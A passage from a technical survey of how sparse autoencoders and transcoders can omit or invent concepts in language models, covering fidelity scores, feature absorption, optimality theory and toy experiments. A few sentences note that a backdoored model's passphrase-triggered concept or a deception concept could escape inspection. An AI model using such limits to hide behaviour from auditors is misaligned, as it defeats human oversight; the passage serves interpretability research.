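where the bracket counts 1 if both models rank the same token first and 0 otherwise. This score ignores how confident either model is, so it can disagree with KL divergence. Suppose the original gives "Camden" a probability of 0.6 and "Hackney" 0.4, and the surrogate swaps the two. The top token changes, and the KL divergence is 0.08. If the probabilities instead go from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.7 and 0.3, the top token stays the same, although the KL divergence is larger, at 0.12.

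Improvements can also look bigger on one score than on the other. *How Divergence Becomes Decision Flips in Compressed Language Models* (2026) compares two ways of storing a model's weights at lower precision. The better method's KL divergence was 0.29 to 0.57 times the other's, but its rate of changed top tokens was 0.55 to 0.77 times the other's. This is close to what we would expect if the rate of changed tokens were proportional to the square root of KL divergence, since $\sqrt{0.29}\approx 0.54$ and $\sqrt{0.57}\approx 0.75$. Surrogates may distribute their errors differently from compressed models, but the result is a reason not to assume that halving KL divergence halves the number of changed predictions.

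The best-known top-token result comes from Ameisen and colleagues, whose largest CLT for the 18-layer model matched the original model's top token on 50% of prompts. They sampled the prompts at random from the Pile, a public collection of text, excluding its books. To filter out "boring" tokens, they kept only prompts where the original model was right but less than 80% confident. One prompt ends with "stay and work in her lab over the", and the next word is "summer". The match would probably be higher on ordinary text, because much of it is easy to predict. The selection also leaves out every position where the original model was wrong, so the figure doesn't measure whether the surrogate reproduces the model's mistakes.

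### What the surrogate receives as input

All of these output scores depend on how many MLP blocks are replaced at once and what input the surrogates receive. Researchers can replace one block at a time and average the results, or replace several together. When several are replaced, each surrogate can receive either the original network's activations (clean input) or the activations produced with the earlier surrogates in place, including their errors (error-propagating input).

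Bushnaq and colleagues trained separate sets of transcoders under these conditions and tested each set under all of them. They trained the transcoders to match the network's output distribution, which is not the usual objective. The table gives the increase in loss for per-layer transcoders. A smaller increase is better.

| Trained with | Tested with | Increase in loss |
|---|---|---|
| Clean input | Clean input | 0.18 at best |
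| Clean input | Error-propagating input | about 2.9 to 3.5 |
| Error-propagating input | Error-propagating input | 0.32 at best |
| Error-propagating input | Clean input | about 1.6 to 2.2 |
| One block replaced | One block replaced | 0.13 to 0.19 |
| One block replaced | All four blocks replaced | 0.56 to 0.99 |

A surrogate that computed the same function as its MLP block should do about equally well in all conditions. The transcoders did 3 to 20 times worse when the test conditions differed from the training conditions, and CLTs showed the same pattern. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the transcoders trained with error-propagating input had partly learned to correct one another's errors, which is unnecessary in the original network. Some of their latents may therefore represent these corrections rather than anything in the network.

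Bushnaq and colleagues were promoting a rival method. It was steadier across conditions, with increases of 0.32 to 0.42, but the best transcoders beat it when training and testing conditions matched. Transcoders trained in the usual way, to predict each block's output from clean input, have less chance to learn such corrections. Even so, a fidelity score means little without a description of what input the surrogates received and how many blocks they replaced.

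### Scores of attribution graphs

An attribution graph always reproduces the network's output on its prompt because it includes error nodes. The useful measure is therefore how much of the influence on that output comes from those nodes. Ameisen and colleagues calculate influence as follows.

1. Take the absolute value of every edge, and scale the edges into each node so that they add up to 1. Call the resulting matrix $A$, where $A_{ts}$ is the share of node $t$'s input that comes from node $s$.
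2. Add up paths of every length: $B=A+A^2+A^3+\cdots=(I-A)^{-1}-I$.
3. Average the rows of $B$ that belong to the candidate next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Entry $s$ of the result, $I_s$, is the influence of node $s$ on the output.

The replacement score is the total influence of the prompt tokens:

$$R=\sum_{s\,\in\,\text{prompt tokens}} I_s .$$

Any path traced backwards from the output ends at either a prompt token or an error node, since neither has incoming edges. $R$ is therefore the share of influence that runs all the way from prompt to output through latents. The completeness score gives partial credit. *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution* (2026) describes it as the fraction of each node's input that does not come from error nodes, weighted by the node's influence:

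$$C=\frac{\sum_t w_t\left(1-\sum_{e\,\in\,\text{errors}}A_{te}\right)}{\sum_t w_t}.$$

Here $t$ runs over the nodes with incoming edges, and $w_t$ is $I_t$ if $t$ is a latent and the token's probability if $t$ is a candidate next token. Researchers compute both scores for each prompt and then average over prompts.

Suppose every node gets 20% of its input from error nodes. Completeness is then 0.80 regardless of path length. Replacement is $0.8^2=0.64$ for paths with two edges and $0.8^4=0.41$ for paths with four, because each extra edge is another place where an error node can enter.

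Path length seems to explain most of the difference in replacement score between the two kinds of transcoder in the 2025 results. Ameisen and colleagues show example graphs for the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which continues with "telephone". The graph for the cross-layer transcoder (CLT) with 10 million latents has a completeness of 0.80 and a replacement score of 0.61. The graph for per-layer transcoders with the same total number of latents has scores of 0.78 and 0.37. Their average scores over 260 prompts also improved most in the change from per-layer to cross-layer. For another pair of example graphs, they give average path lengths of 2.3 for the CLT and 3.7 for the per-layer transcoders. As a rough check, $0.80^{2.3}\approx 0.60$ and $0.78^{3.7}\approx 0.40$, which are close to the replacement scores. The CLT graph thus has nearly as much error at each step but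 fewer steps.

A graph with fewer steps is an improvement only if the network also takes fewer steps. On the prompt "Zagreb:Croatia::Copenhagen:", the per-layer graph contained a path of seven Copenhagen latents in a row, which the CLT graph reduced to latents in layer 1. Ameisen and colleagues saw Copenhagen and Denmark latents reinforcing one another in the per-layer graph. They point out that if the network does this, the CLT graph is mechanistically unfaithful, even though its replacement score is higher.

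*CLT-Forge* reports graph scores of about 0.95 for completeness and 0.8 for replacement. Both are higher than Anthropic's, although the *CLT-Forge* surrogates explain less variance, so a graph score can't be inferred from the fraction of variance unexplained (FVU). Because the networks and prompts differ, the higher scores don't show that the *CLT-Forge* surrogates are better.

The scores also leave out several things.

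- Because step 1 uses absolute values, two large contributions that cancel each other still count as influence.
- The scores treat attention weights as given. After a sentence about visiting Aunt Sally, Claude 3.5 Haiku can complete "Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt" with "Sally". The graph shows that "Sally" came from earlier in the text, but not why attention selected that word, and neither score counts this as a gap.
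- Pruned nodes can count as errors or not. For one acronym prompt, Ameisen and colleagues give a completeness of 0.87 with 236 nodes and 0.58 with 27, counting what they pruned as error.
- The names do not always mean the same calculation. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses versions in which only latents that belong to a labelled group count as explained.

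An average over prompts can also hide a complete failure on one of them. When Ameisen and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku, in scrambled spelling, for password-stealing code, almost all the nodes at the scrambled tokens were error nodes, and the researchers could not trace where the model's refusal came from.

### When the scores disagree

Shabalin and Piotrowski's 2026 comparison of transcoders with the network's own neurons is a clear case of KL divergence and FVU giving opposite rankings. They kept only the most active neurons at each token, treating positive and negative activations as separate units. On Gemma 3 4B, this pruning alone gave a high KL divergence and an FVU above 1. After they trained a linear map to correct the pruned output, the neurons had a lower KL divergence than the transcoders but still a substantially higher FVU. Adding further trained terms to the correction lowered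 the FVU but not the KL divergence.

They attribute this to transcoders learning some things that help to reproduce activations but don't affect the network's behaviour. The comparison somewhat favours the neurons, because the correction's training loss included KL divergence, whereas transcoders normally learn only to match activations. The same short extra training might have helped the transcoders too. But the same pruned neurons came to explain more variance with no gain in KL divergence, and that result doesn't depend on the comparison with transcoders.

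FVU measures an error by its length, but the error's effect on later layers depends on its direction. In the worked example, a latent in the next layer had the encoder vector $(0.5,\,2)$. The surrogate error $(0.2,\,-0.1)$ changes that latent's input by $-0.1$. An error of $(0.1,\,0.2)$ has the same length, so it contributes equally to FVU, but it changes the input by 0.45. A surrogate can therefore omit something that adds little variance but has a large effect on later layers. It can also use latents to reproduce variance that has no effect on later layers.

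The replacement score gives another ranking. Shabalin and Piotrowski found that, at 10 to 100 active units per token, the Gemma Scope 2 transcoders had higher replacement scores than pruned neurons, but the TopK transcoders did not. They class the score, despite its name, with FVU as a measure of reconstruction, because the graph adds the surrogate errors back in. The ranking of SAEs can also depend on the metric. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, the SAE with the best completeness and replacement scores had a slightly worse normalised error than a plain SAE (0.167 against 0.162).

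High fidelity also doesn't mean that the latents are interpretable. In *Faithful Is Not Interpretable*, Batra, Khandelwal and colleagues examined seven audio encoders, networks that turn sound into vectors for other programs to use. They trained transcoders to predict one layer's representation from an earlier layer's, and these explained up to 99.8% of the variance. Yet in one encoder, Whisper-S, they found no route between layers that was specific to a single class of sound. Across all the pairs of layers they recorded, explained variance had a correlation of only 0.123 with how specific the latents were, so a straight-line fit on explained variance would account for about 1.5% (0.123²) of the variation in specificity.

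The $R^2$ of 0.998 is less impressive than it looks, because much of a transformer layer's representation is usually copied from the previous layer. If the layer's own update made up 1% of the variance and was unrelated to the rest, copying the input would already explain 99%. A transcoder that predicts only an MLP block's output is not predicting that copied part, so its $R^2$ is not comparable with that of a surrogate that predicts the whole next layer.

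Scores like these need a baseline. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained SAEs with versions in which some parts stay fixed at random values. The trained SAEs scored 0.85 on reconstruction and 0.90 on interpretability, compared with 0.79 and 0.87 for the partly random ones. On a test of editing the model's behaviour, the partly random SAEs scored slightly higher, 0.73 to 0.72. The gaps might differ for transcoders, which have a different target, but the same check would be easy to run. If a partly random transcoder also scored well, a good score would be weak evidence that training had found the network's own features.

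### A rare concept in an average score

Even if all the scores agreed, they would still be averages over tokens. Suppose the borough concept is active on one token in 100,000. When it is active, it adds a vector $c$ to the MLP output, and the squared length of $c$ is 20% of the average token's variance. Write $V$ for the total variance, the denominator of FVU, and $p$ for the frequency of the concept. The concept's share of the total variance is

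$$\frac{p(1-p)\,\lVert c\rVert^2}{V}\approx 10^{-5}\times 0.2 = 2\times 10^{-6},$$

or two millionths. A surrogate with an FVU of 0.10 has a total error 50,000 times larger. If the surrogate omits the concept entirely, and the omission is uncorrelated with its other errors, its FVU rises from 0.100000 to 0.100002.

Such a change would be too small to notice. If the normalised error varies between tokens with a standard deviation of 0.1, an estimate from a million tokens has a standard error of 0.0001, which is 50 times the size of the change. Testing two surrogates on the same tokens would reduce this noise, but separately trained surrogates differ in many ways besides the one latent. Even a perfectly measured FVU of 0.100002 would not look wrong, because there is no independent value that it should match.

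The FVU of 0.10 could come from omitting 50,000 concepts of this kind, if their contributions are uncorrelated. It could also come entirely from small inaccuracies in latents that the surrogate does have, so the score does not show that any concept was omitted. A surrogate with an FVU of 0.01 could still omit 5,000 such concepts. Omitting a single concept of the same strength would raise the FVU by 0.01 only if that concept were active on 5% of all tokens.

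The output scores have the same weakness. If omitting the concept changed the top token every time the concept was active, the share of matching top tokens would fall by 0.001 percentage points. If the omission added 5 units of KL divergence each time, the average would rise by 0.00005. The graph scores may not reflect the concept at all. If the 260 prompts had 50 tokens each, the chance that the concept occurred anywhere in those 13,000 tokens would be about 12%.

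A concept with this frequency is not especially obscure. *CLT-Forge* describes training on 300 million tokens, in which it would occur about 3,000 times.

### Scoring only where the concept is present

The obvious remedy is to average over only those tokens where the concept is present. Using $C$ for that condition,

$$\mathrm{FVU}_C=\frac{\mathbb{E}\left[\lVert y-\hat y\rVert_2^2 \mid C\right]}{V},$$

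where $V$ is still the total variance over ordinary text. (The variance within the chosen tokens would be a poor denominator, because whatever they all share drops out of it.) In the example, a surrogate that represents boroughs as well as it represents everything else scores 0.10. One that omits the concept scores $0.10+0.20=0.30$. With the same variation between tokens as before, 100 examples give a standard error of 0.01, so the difference would be unmistakable.

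A high score could have another cause, such as borough names occurring mainly in council documents that the surrogate handles badly. It would help to compare matched sentences, for example one about Camden and the same sentence about Leeds. Let $\Delta$ be the average difference in the true MLP output between the two sets of sentences, and $\hat\Delta$ the average difference in the surrogate's prediction. Then

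$$\frac{\Delta\cdot\hat\Delta}{\Delta\cdot\Delta}$$

is about 1 if the surrogate reproduces the difference and about 0 if it leaves the difference out. Errors that are equally common in both sets cancel. A value near 1 would still not mean that there is a borough latent, because a skip path or dozens of narrower latents could produce the same difference. To learn whether the surrogate gets there by the network's own steps, researchers also need perturbation tests, in which they change an activation and compare the responses.

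These scores require inputs that are known to contain the concept. Such inputs are easy to find for London boroughs, because there is a published list and a keyword search through 10 million tokens would turn up about 100 examples. There is no such list for "this reply will deceive the user", and a text that mentions deception may not be one on which the network itself uses the concept to deceive. If the network uses a concept only after a secret passphrase, investigators who don't know the passphrase will lack the inputs they need.

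The surrogate cannot supply examples of the concepts it lacks, which the score is meant to detect, because collecting texts on which some latent is active finds only concepts that have a latent. A linear probe could find more examples of a missing concept, but training the probe requires labelled examples. Such scores are therefore most useful for measuring how often a surrogate leaves out concepts that researchers already know the network has.

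## What theory says a sparse surrogate can omit

Scoring a surrogate on the tokens where a concept is present requires examples of that concept. Another approach is to work out theoretically, from the training loss, what a surrogate would omit even if training went perfectly. Most of the results concern SAEs. Some apply equally to transcoders, but others change because a transcoder is trained to predict the output of an MLP block.

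### A threshold on size

Dorrell (2026), in *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries Theory for Interpreting SAE Representations*, writes the loss of an SAE as the squared error plus $2\lambda$ times the sum of the activations, with every decoder vector of length 1. Suppose a single feature adds a vector of length $a$ to the target when it is active, in a direction that no other feature shares. If a latent for this feature has activation $z$, the loss at that token is

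$$(a-z)^2+2\lambda z,\qquad z\ge 0.$$

By the same calculation as for shrinkage, and ignoring the SAE's bias, the best activation is $z=\max(0,\,a-\lambda)$. When $a$ is larger than $\lambda$, the loss at this point is $\lambda^2+2\lambda(a-\lambda)=2a\lambda-\lambda^2$. Without a latent it is $a^2$, so the latent saves

$$a^2-2a\lambda+\lambda^2=(a-\lambda)^2$$

each time the feature is active. When $a$ is $\lambda$ or less, the best latent is one that never activates, so the feature stays in the error however common it is. A larger feature that is active on a share $p$ of tokens saves $p(a-\lambda)^2$ per token on average. If there are too few latents for all such features, the loss is lowest when the latents go to the features with the largest savings.

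Here are three unrelated features with $\lambda=0.5$.

| Feature | Size $a$ | Share of tokens | Saving when active | Average saving per token | Average squared error if omitted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formal tone | 0.4 | 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.032 |
| Cricket | 1.5 | 0.1% | 1 | 0.001 | 0.00225 |
| London borough | 3.5 | 0.001% | 9 | 0.00009 | 0.00012 |

If the surrogate has room for only one latent, that latent represents cricket. The borough feature would need a size of 10.5 to tie with cricket for that place. Formal tone never has its own latent, although omitting it adds 14 times as much squared error as omitting cricket.

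This ranking depends on $\lambda$, which the researchers choose. For the same network with $\lambda=0.2$, the average savings become 0.008 for formal tone, 0.0017 for cricket and 0.00011 for boroughs, so formal tone moves from last place to first.

Other sparsity methods change the threshold. The tanh penalty adds about $\lambda$ to the loss for each active latent, regardless of its strength, so using a latent lowers the total loss when $a^2$ exceeds roughly $\lambda$. TopK has no fixed threshold on size.

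For a transcoder, $a$ is the length of the vector that the MLP block writes in response to the feature. A borough feature that is large in the residual stream can therefore fall below the threshold if the block writes little in response. In a cross-layer transcoder, the outputs to different layers combine. If four MLP blocks each write a vector of length 0.4 in response to a feature, the feature is below the threshold of 0.5 in every per-layer transcoder. The combined length is $\sqrt{4\times 0.4^2}=0.8$, which is above the threshold for a single cross-layer latent.

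### What an optimal dictionary leaves in the error

Features in a real network overlap and occur together, so the single-feature calculation is only a starting point. Dorrell considers all the latents at once. He assumes that the activations can take whatever non-negative values minimise the loss, whereas a real SAE must compute them with a simple encoder. He derives conditions that an optimal dictionary (the set of decoder vectors) must satisfy if no small change to the activations can lower the loss.

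One of these conditions concerns missed features. Let $u$ be the direction of a missed feature, $s$ its activation minus its average, and $\sigma^2$ the variance of $s$. For every latent $d$ with decoder vector $w_d$,

$$-\,w_d\cdot u\;\in\;\frac{\lambda}{\sigma^2}\Bigl[\min_{z_d=0}s,\;\max_{z_d=0}s\Bigr].$$

The interval covers the values that the missed feature takes while latent $d$ is inactive. If those values fall both above and below the feature's average, the interval contains zero. A feature orthogonal to every decoder vector then satisfies the condition whatever its size. So a dictionary can be optimal in this sense even when a large feature, independent of all the dictionary's latents, is left entirely in the error.

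A spare latent could still pick up that feature. Dorrell shows that further latents cannot lower the loss once the error at every token has length $\lambda$ or less. This test applies to the whole error, not to each feature separately. For example, suppose $\lambda=0.5$ and the error contains two features of size 0.4 at right angles. A latent for either feature alone would not lower the loss. When both are active, however, the error has length 0.57, so a latent for their combination would lower it. That latent would stay inactive when only one feature was present, so someone searching for either feature would find at most a latent for their conjunction.

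The condition has a different effect on features in a hierarchy. Suppose "Hackney" is a missed feature that is active only when a "London borough" latent is active. While that latent is inactive, $s$ always has the same negative value, so the interval shrinks to one point. The borough latent's decoder vector must then include a fixed component along the Hackney direction, even if the two directions are orthogonal in the network.

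### Why broad concepts split

If both features have latents, a second condition applies. For latents $j$ and $k$, let $\bar z_j$ be the average activation of $j$ and $\theta$ the angle between their decoder vectors. The condition for the pair is

$$-\cos\theta\;\in\;\Bigl[\min_{z_k=0}\frac{z_j}{\bar z_j}-1,\;\max_{z_k=0}\frac{z_j}{\bar z_j}-1\Bigr].$$

If $j$ is cricket and $k$ is London boroughs, the cricket latent is sometimes inactive and sometimes far above its average on tokens without a borough. The interval runs from −1 to some large number, so the condition allows any angle. If $j is Hackney instead, its latent is always inactive on tokens without a borough, and the interval is the single point −1. The condition then requires $\cos\theta=1$, which would make the two decoder vectors identical. An optimal dictionary therefore cannot contain one latent for all boroughs and another for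 Hackney.

A sparse surrogate can contain separate latents for Hackney, Camden and the other London boroughs, because these are mutually exclusive. This is feature splitting, which researchers had already seen in SAEs of different widths. In one well-known case, a small SAE had a single latent for base64, a way of writing data as text. Larger SAEs had separate latents for digits in base64, letters in base64 and base64 that encodes plain (ASCII) text. Under Dorrell's conditions, we should expect the surrogate to lack a general latent even when the network has the general feature.

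Making the SAE wider does not stop the splitting. If two latents at right angles are both active at strength 1, the penalty totals 2. A single latent pointing along their sum reproduces the same vector with an activation of 1.41. With unlimited latents, the loss therefore favours a separate latent for every distinct direction in the data, and the latents never converge to the network's features.

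Dorrell tested the conditions on an SAE for GPT2-small trained on OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. Among 3,700 latents, or about 14 million pairs, he found no violations on that kind of text. He also found none on English Wikipedia, but he did find some on French and German Wikipedia and on computer code. Violations also became more common as he applied the SAE to more distant layers. In one case, a latent for French loan words, which is rarely active in English, was active across much of French Wikipedia. It was active whenever a latent for a word meaning "as" or "like" was, so the two now formed a hierarchy.

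This happens because the conditions depend on which latents are active together, which varies with the text, so a dictionary that is optimal for one collection of text can suit another poorly. In the SAE's error on code, Dorrell also found structure that the SAE could usefully have represented. A violation takes little compute to check for and is a warning sign that a search has moved outside the range of text that the SAE fits. Passing the test is weaker evidence that the SAE fits the text, because the conditions are necessary but not sufficient, and Dorrell checked only pairs and samples of latents.

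The mathematics also applies to a transcoder if the target is the MLP block's output and the activations can vary freely. A real transcoder must compute its activations from the block's input, not from the target, so it may fall further short of the ideal than an SAE does.

### Feature absorption

In feature absorption, the dictionary keeps the general latent, but that latent is inactive on certain examples, where a more specific latent supplies the general feature's direction.

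Let the perpendicular unit vectors $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the directions for "London borough" and "Hackney". A token about Camden has the activation $f_1$, and a token about Hackney has $f_1+f_2$. The table compares two SAEs.

| | Separate latents | Absorption |
|---|---|---|
| General latent, encoder and decoder | $f_1$ and $f_1$ | $f_1-f_2$ and $f_1$ |
| Hackney latent, encoder and decoder | $f_2$ and $f_2$ | $f_2$ and $f_1+f_2$ |
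| Activations on Camden | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |
| Activations on Hackney | 1 and 1 | 0 and 1 |
| Reconstruction of Hackney | $f_1+f_2$ | $f_1+f_2$ |

Solutions with and without absorption both reconstruct every token exactly, so they get the same result on any fidelity score. Absorption uses less total activation. If 20% of tokens have only the general feature and 5% have both features, the average total activation per token falls from 0.30 to 0.25. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, prove that the sparsity penalty falls steadily as absorption increases. Their proof does not penalize longer decoder vectors. If the penalty includes decoder length, the average with absorption is 0.27, which is still below 0.30.

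They confirmed this in a toy experiment with four features at right angles in 50 dimensions and an SAE with four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four. When one feature occurred only alongside another, absorption appeared, but the two independent features were unaffected. Absorption also appeared when the hierarchy was not strict. When the specific feature accompanied the general one 95% of the time, the general latent's activation dropped from 1.00 to 0.67 whenever both were present.

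Chanin and colleagues then looked for absorption in SAEs for the language model Gemma-2-2B. They asked the model for the first letter of words and trained linear probes to read that letter from its activations. One latent seemed to represent "starts with S" but was inactive on "short", even though the probe classified the word correctly and the model could give its first letter. A latent for the word "short" was active instead. Its decoder vector was only about a fifth as aligned with the probe as the general latent's, but its activation was about five times as large, so it contributed a similar amount of the "starts with S" direction.

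To check that this affected the model's answer, they set the "short" latent to zero, which changed the answer far more than zeroing any other latent. They then removed the probe's direction from the latent's decoder vector and repeated the test, and the effect disappeared. The latent had therefore been supplying the first-letter information, although anyone reading its top examples would label it "short".

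Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of public ones, and it was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. They think their method undercounts absorption because it leaves out cases where several latents share the absorbed direction or where the general latent is still weakly active.

Paulo and colleagues found absorption in transcoders too. The calculation above still applies when the encoder vectors refer to a block's input and the decoder vectors to its output, but only if the block writes something specific to Hackney. If the block treats all boroughs alike, a general latent alone reproduces its output, and a separate Hackney latent has no advantage.

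Some newer evidence suggests that splitting and absorption are not inevitable. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the decoder vectors in an SAE with 4,096 latents had a close match in every larger SAE. In the SAE with 512 latents, a latent for the prefix "a" was active on 96% of inputs beginning with "ab". This fell to 24% in the SAE with 2,048 latents, where a separate latent covered "ab". At the largest widths, a general latent returned.

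The dip disappeared when the smaller SAEs had as many active latents per text as the largest ones. This is compatible with Dorrell's results, which assume a penalty on activation strength. Merging a general and a specific feature always reduces that penalty, but merging has no such benefit under TopK if $k$ is large enough for both features. A missing general latent may therefore reflect the sparsity setting, and searching several widths and values of $k$ gives a better chance of finding one.

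### When the true features are unique

An identifiability theorem gives conditions under which only one set of features could have produced the data, ignoring the features' order and scale. Squires and Ravikumar derive a classical theorem of this kind for the sort of model SAEs assume. It requires the following conditions:

- Every activation vector is exactly a linear combination of feature directions.
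- At most $s$ features are active at once.
- Any $2s$ of the directions are linearly independent, meaning that none of them is a combination of the others.
- The data include every combination of $s$ features, at all strengths.

The number $2s$ comes from comparing two explanations of the same vector. If each uses at most $s$ features, subtracting one from the other gives a combination of at most $2s$ directions that adds up to zero. If those directions are linearly independent, every coefficient in the combination must be zero, so the two explanations are the same. In the earlier example of five directions forming a pentagon in a plane, any two are independent but any three are not, so the theorem covers only data in which one feature is active at a time.

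Nobody knows whether trained language models meet these conditions. The first is an exact version of the strong linear hypothesis, which is in doubt. Nobody knows how many features are active at once, because nobody has the full list. Researchers can test the decoder vectors of a finished SAE for independence, but the test can't cover any feature the SAE missed. Hierarchies break the last condition, since no text mentions Hackney as a borough without mentioning a borough. Squires and Ravikumar also note that the usual SAE setup leaves out the independence condition and so lacks the same guarantee.

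Even if the features are unique, a surrogate with too few latents cannot have one for each. Peng, Kleinberg and Garg prove a result for this case. Let $p_i$ be the share of inputs on which feature $i$ is active, and number the features from most to least common. A dictionary with $m$ latents and a nearly optimal loss recovers feature $i$ if

$$p_i\;\ge\;C\sum_{j>m}p_j .$$

The sum is the combined frequency of all but the $m$ most common features, and $C$ is a constant that does not depend on $m$. The theorem assumes, among other things, exact linearity and the right number of active latents. A second version allows for hierarchies.

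In principle, the theorem could support an absence claim, because a network could not have a feature that was common enough for guaranteed recovery but missing from the dictionary. Researchers would need to know $C$ and the combined frequency of undiscovered features to make this argument. The guarantee also covers few features. If frequencies fall off as $1/i^2$, the number covered grows only as $\sqrt m$, which for 131,072 latents is 362 times an unknown constant. SAEs recovered many more features in simulations than the theorem guarantees, but a rare concept such as "London borough" would probably lie outside the guaranteed range.

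The theorem would apply to transcoders only if the MLP outputs had the required sparse structure and the encoder could compute the right activations from the block's input.

### Two attempts at guarantees

No inspection method can guarantee absence for every possible network. Cryptographers have shown that, under standard assumptions, someone can plant behaviours that no efficient inspection will find. Two papers from 2026 aim for narrower guarantees about particular SAEs.

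Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *When Can We Trust the Sparse Lens?*, bound a language model's population risk, which is its average prediction loss over all text from some source. They replace the activations at one layer with an SAE's reconstruction and run the rest of the model as usual. This modified model is the proxy. It may use only those latents that were active somewhere in a separate calibration sample. With high probability,

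$$R(M)\;\le\;\hat R_{\mathrm{proxy}}+\hat\varepsilon+\Delta\,\hat\eta+\text{sampling terms}.$$

Here $R(M)$ is the original model's risk and $\hat R_{\mathrm{proxy}}$ is the proxy's measured loss. The term $\hat\varepsilon$ is the average change in loss that the SAE causes, and $\hat\eta$ is the share of test texts that need a latent from outside the calibration sample. The term $\Delta$ is the largest possible difference between two losses, which is finite because the losses are computed after averaging each prediction with a uniform guess.

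The bound counts as informative if it is lower than the loss from guessing uniformly among all tokens. For Llama-3-8B with an SAE at layer 30, the bound was 8.2 bits per token, compared with 17.0 for uniform guessing. The bounds for GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2B were also informative. A bound computed from Llama's test loss without an SAE was tighter, at 5.6 bits. The SAE version is meant to test whether the reconstruction keeps enough information to support a bound at all.

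That standard is easy to meet. At layer 20 of Llama-3-8B, the bound was informative at 12.6 bits, even though inserting the SAE left the model's top token matching the original's only 36% of the time.

The guarantee concerns the original model's average loss and does not cover individual features, as Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal say. Like the other averages, this one would barely change if the SAE omitted a concept as rare as "London borough". The term $\hat\eta$ would not reveal the omission either, because it counts SAE latents absent from the calibration sample, and a missed feature has no latent. The argument uses only measured losses, so it would also apply to a transcoder, with the same limitation.

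Deshpande (2026) proves by example, in *Decoder-Preserving Sparse Autoencoders*, that two SAEs can have equal error and equal sparsity but lose different information. One reconstruction damages only the first coordinate of the activations, and another damages only the second. Their squared errors are the same, but only the first makes a linear readout of the first coordinate less accurate, where a readout is a regularised linear regression that predicts some target from the activations.

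His SAEs therefore have an extra training term. It compares the predictions of readouts fitted to the original activations with those of readouts fitted afresh to the reconstruction. Researchers choose the family of targets that the term should protect, which may be all possible targets with equal weight. For any target $y$ in that family,

$$\lVert K_X\,y-K_{\hat X}\,y\rVert^2\;\le\;D^2\;y^\top\Sigma^{+}y,$$

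where $K_X y$ and $K_{\hat X}y$ are the two sets of predictions, $\Sigma$ describes the chosen family ($\Sigma^{+}$ is its pseudoinverse), and $D^2$ is the measured disagreement over that family. The bound holds only for the batch of activations on which $D^2$ was measured, and Deshpande says that it is not a guarantee for new samples.

On GPT-2 small, the extra term reduced the disagreement on held-out data by about 11% with no loss of reconstruction quality, though ordinary SAEs did clearly better on 9% to 10% of random targets. On Pythia-160M, another small language model, probes limited to five latents did slightly worse with the new SAE than with an ordinary one. Keeping a concept readable from the reconstruction therefore does not give it a latent of its own.

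The GPT-2 experiment gave all targets equal weight, which requires no labels. The bound then covers every concept, but $D^2$ adds up the disagreement over all directions, so the bound can be loose for any one of them. To protect "London borough" specifically, researchers must already have thought of boroughs and labelled some examples. If they protect only a chosen family of concepts, the bound does not cover others. For a concept the bound covers, a small value shows that the reconstruction keeps whatever a linear readout could find in the original activations. If that readout finds nothing, the concept is absent from that batch in the probe sense, but researchers could have learned this from the original activations without an SAE.

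The training term could also compare readouts from an MLP block's true output with those from a transcoder's prediction. It would then preserve the information about boroughs that the block adds to the residual stream, but not the information that was already there.

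## Experiments on small networks whose workings are known

The training loss allows a surrogate to omit features, but nobody can count the omissions in a language model without a full list of its features. Researchers therefore also test surrogates on small networks they designed and on artificial activations made by adding up known directions. They can then compare the latents with the true features one by one and look for latents that match none of them.

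### A latent for something the network lacks

Olah (2025), in *A Toy Model of Mechanistic (Un)Faithfulness*, trained transcoders on a network that computes absolute values. Each output is

$$y_i=\mathrm{ReLU}(x_i)+\mathrm{ReLU}(-x_i),$$

so the network has two neurons per coordinate, and no neuron reads more than one coordinate. In the training data, each coordinate was either zero or a random number between −1 and 1. On such data the transcoder learned almost exactly the network's own neurons.

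Olah then made 5% of the inputs copies of a single point, $p=(1,1,1,0,0,\dots)$. The transcoder now had an extra latent, which adds

$$p\cdot\mathrm{ReLU}(g\,p\cdot x-b)$$

to the prediction, where $g$ and $b$ are learned numbers. If $g=1$ and $b=2$, say, this latent is active only when the first three coordinates add up to more than 2. At $p$ they add up to 3, so the latent has an activation of 1 and outputs exactly $p$. The network has no neuron for this point, so the transcoder has memorised something that the network has not.

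The latent appears because it makes the surrogate sparser. The network's own solution needs three active latents at $p$, whereas the extra latent is enough by itself. This lowers the tanh penalty that Olah used by about $2\lambda$ each time $p$ occurs.

This saving requires the three ordinary latents to be inactive at $p$, and Olah found that their weights had rotated to make them inactive there. For example, the latent for the first coordinate could have the encoder vector $(1,-\tfrac12,-\tfrac12)$. It would then give 0 at $p$ and the correct value of 1 at $(1,0,0)$, but 0.75 instead of 1 at $(1,\tfrac12,0)$. The invented latent therefore makes the ordinary ones less accurate on some other inputs.

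It also affects searches, because someone who examined the transcoder only at $p$ would find a single latent for the whole point and no sign of the three features that the network uses there. The effect resembles absorption, except that in absorption the specific feature exists in the network.

Whether a latent for a repeated point forms depends on how often the point repeats multiplied by the strength of the sparsity penalty. Licence notices and other standard passages recur in real training text, but none makes up close to 5% of it. A latent for such a passage could, however, replace dozens of ordinary latents instead of three. Language models also memorise some passages, and a latent for one of those would be correct.

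### Matching Jacobians

The outputs of the transcoder and the network agree at $p$, so a fidelity score at that point cannot tell them apart. Their responses to small changes do differ. A layer's Jacobian at a given input is the matrix that shows how much each output changes when each input changes slightly. For the first three coordinates at $p$, with only the extra latent active and $g=1$, the two Jacobians are

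$$J_{\mathrm{MLP}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&0&0\\0&1&0\\0&0&1\end{pmatrix},\qquad
J_{\mathrm{TC}}=\begin{pmatrix}1&1&1\\1&1&1\\1&1&1\end{pmatrix}.$$

If the first input falls from 1 to 0.9, the network lowers only the first output, but the transcoder lowers all three.

Olah proposes adding the squared difference between the Jacobians to the training loss:

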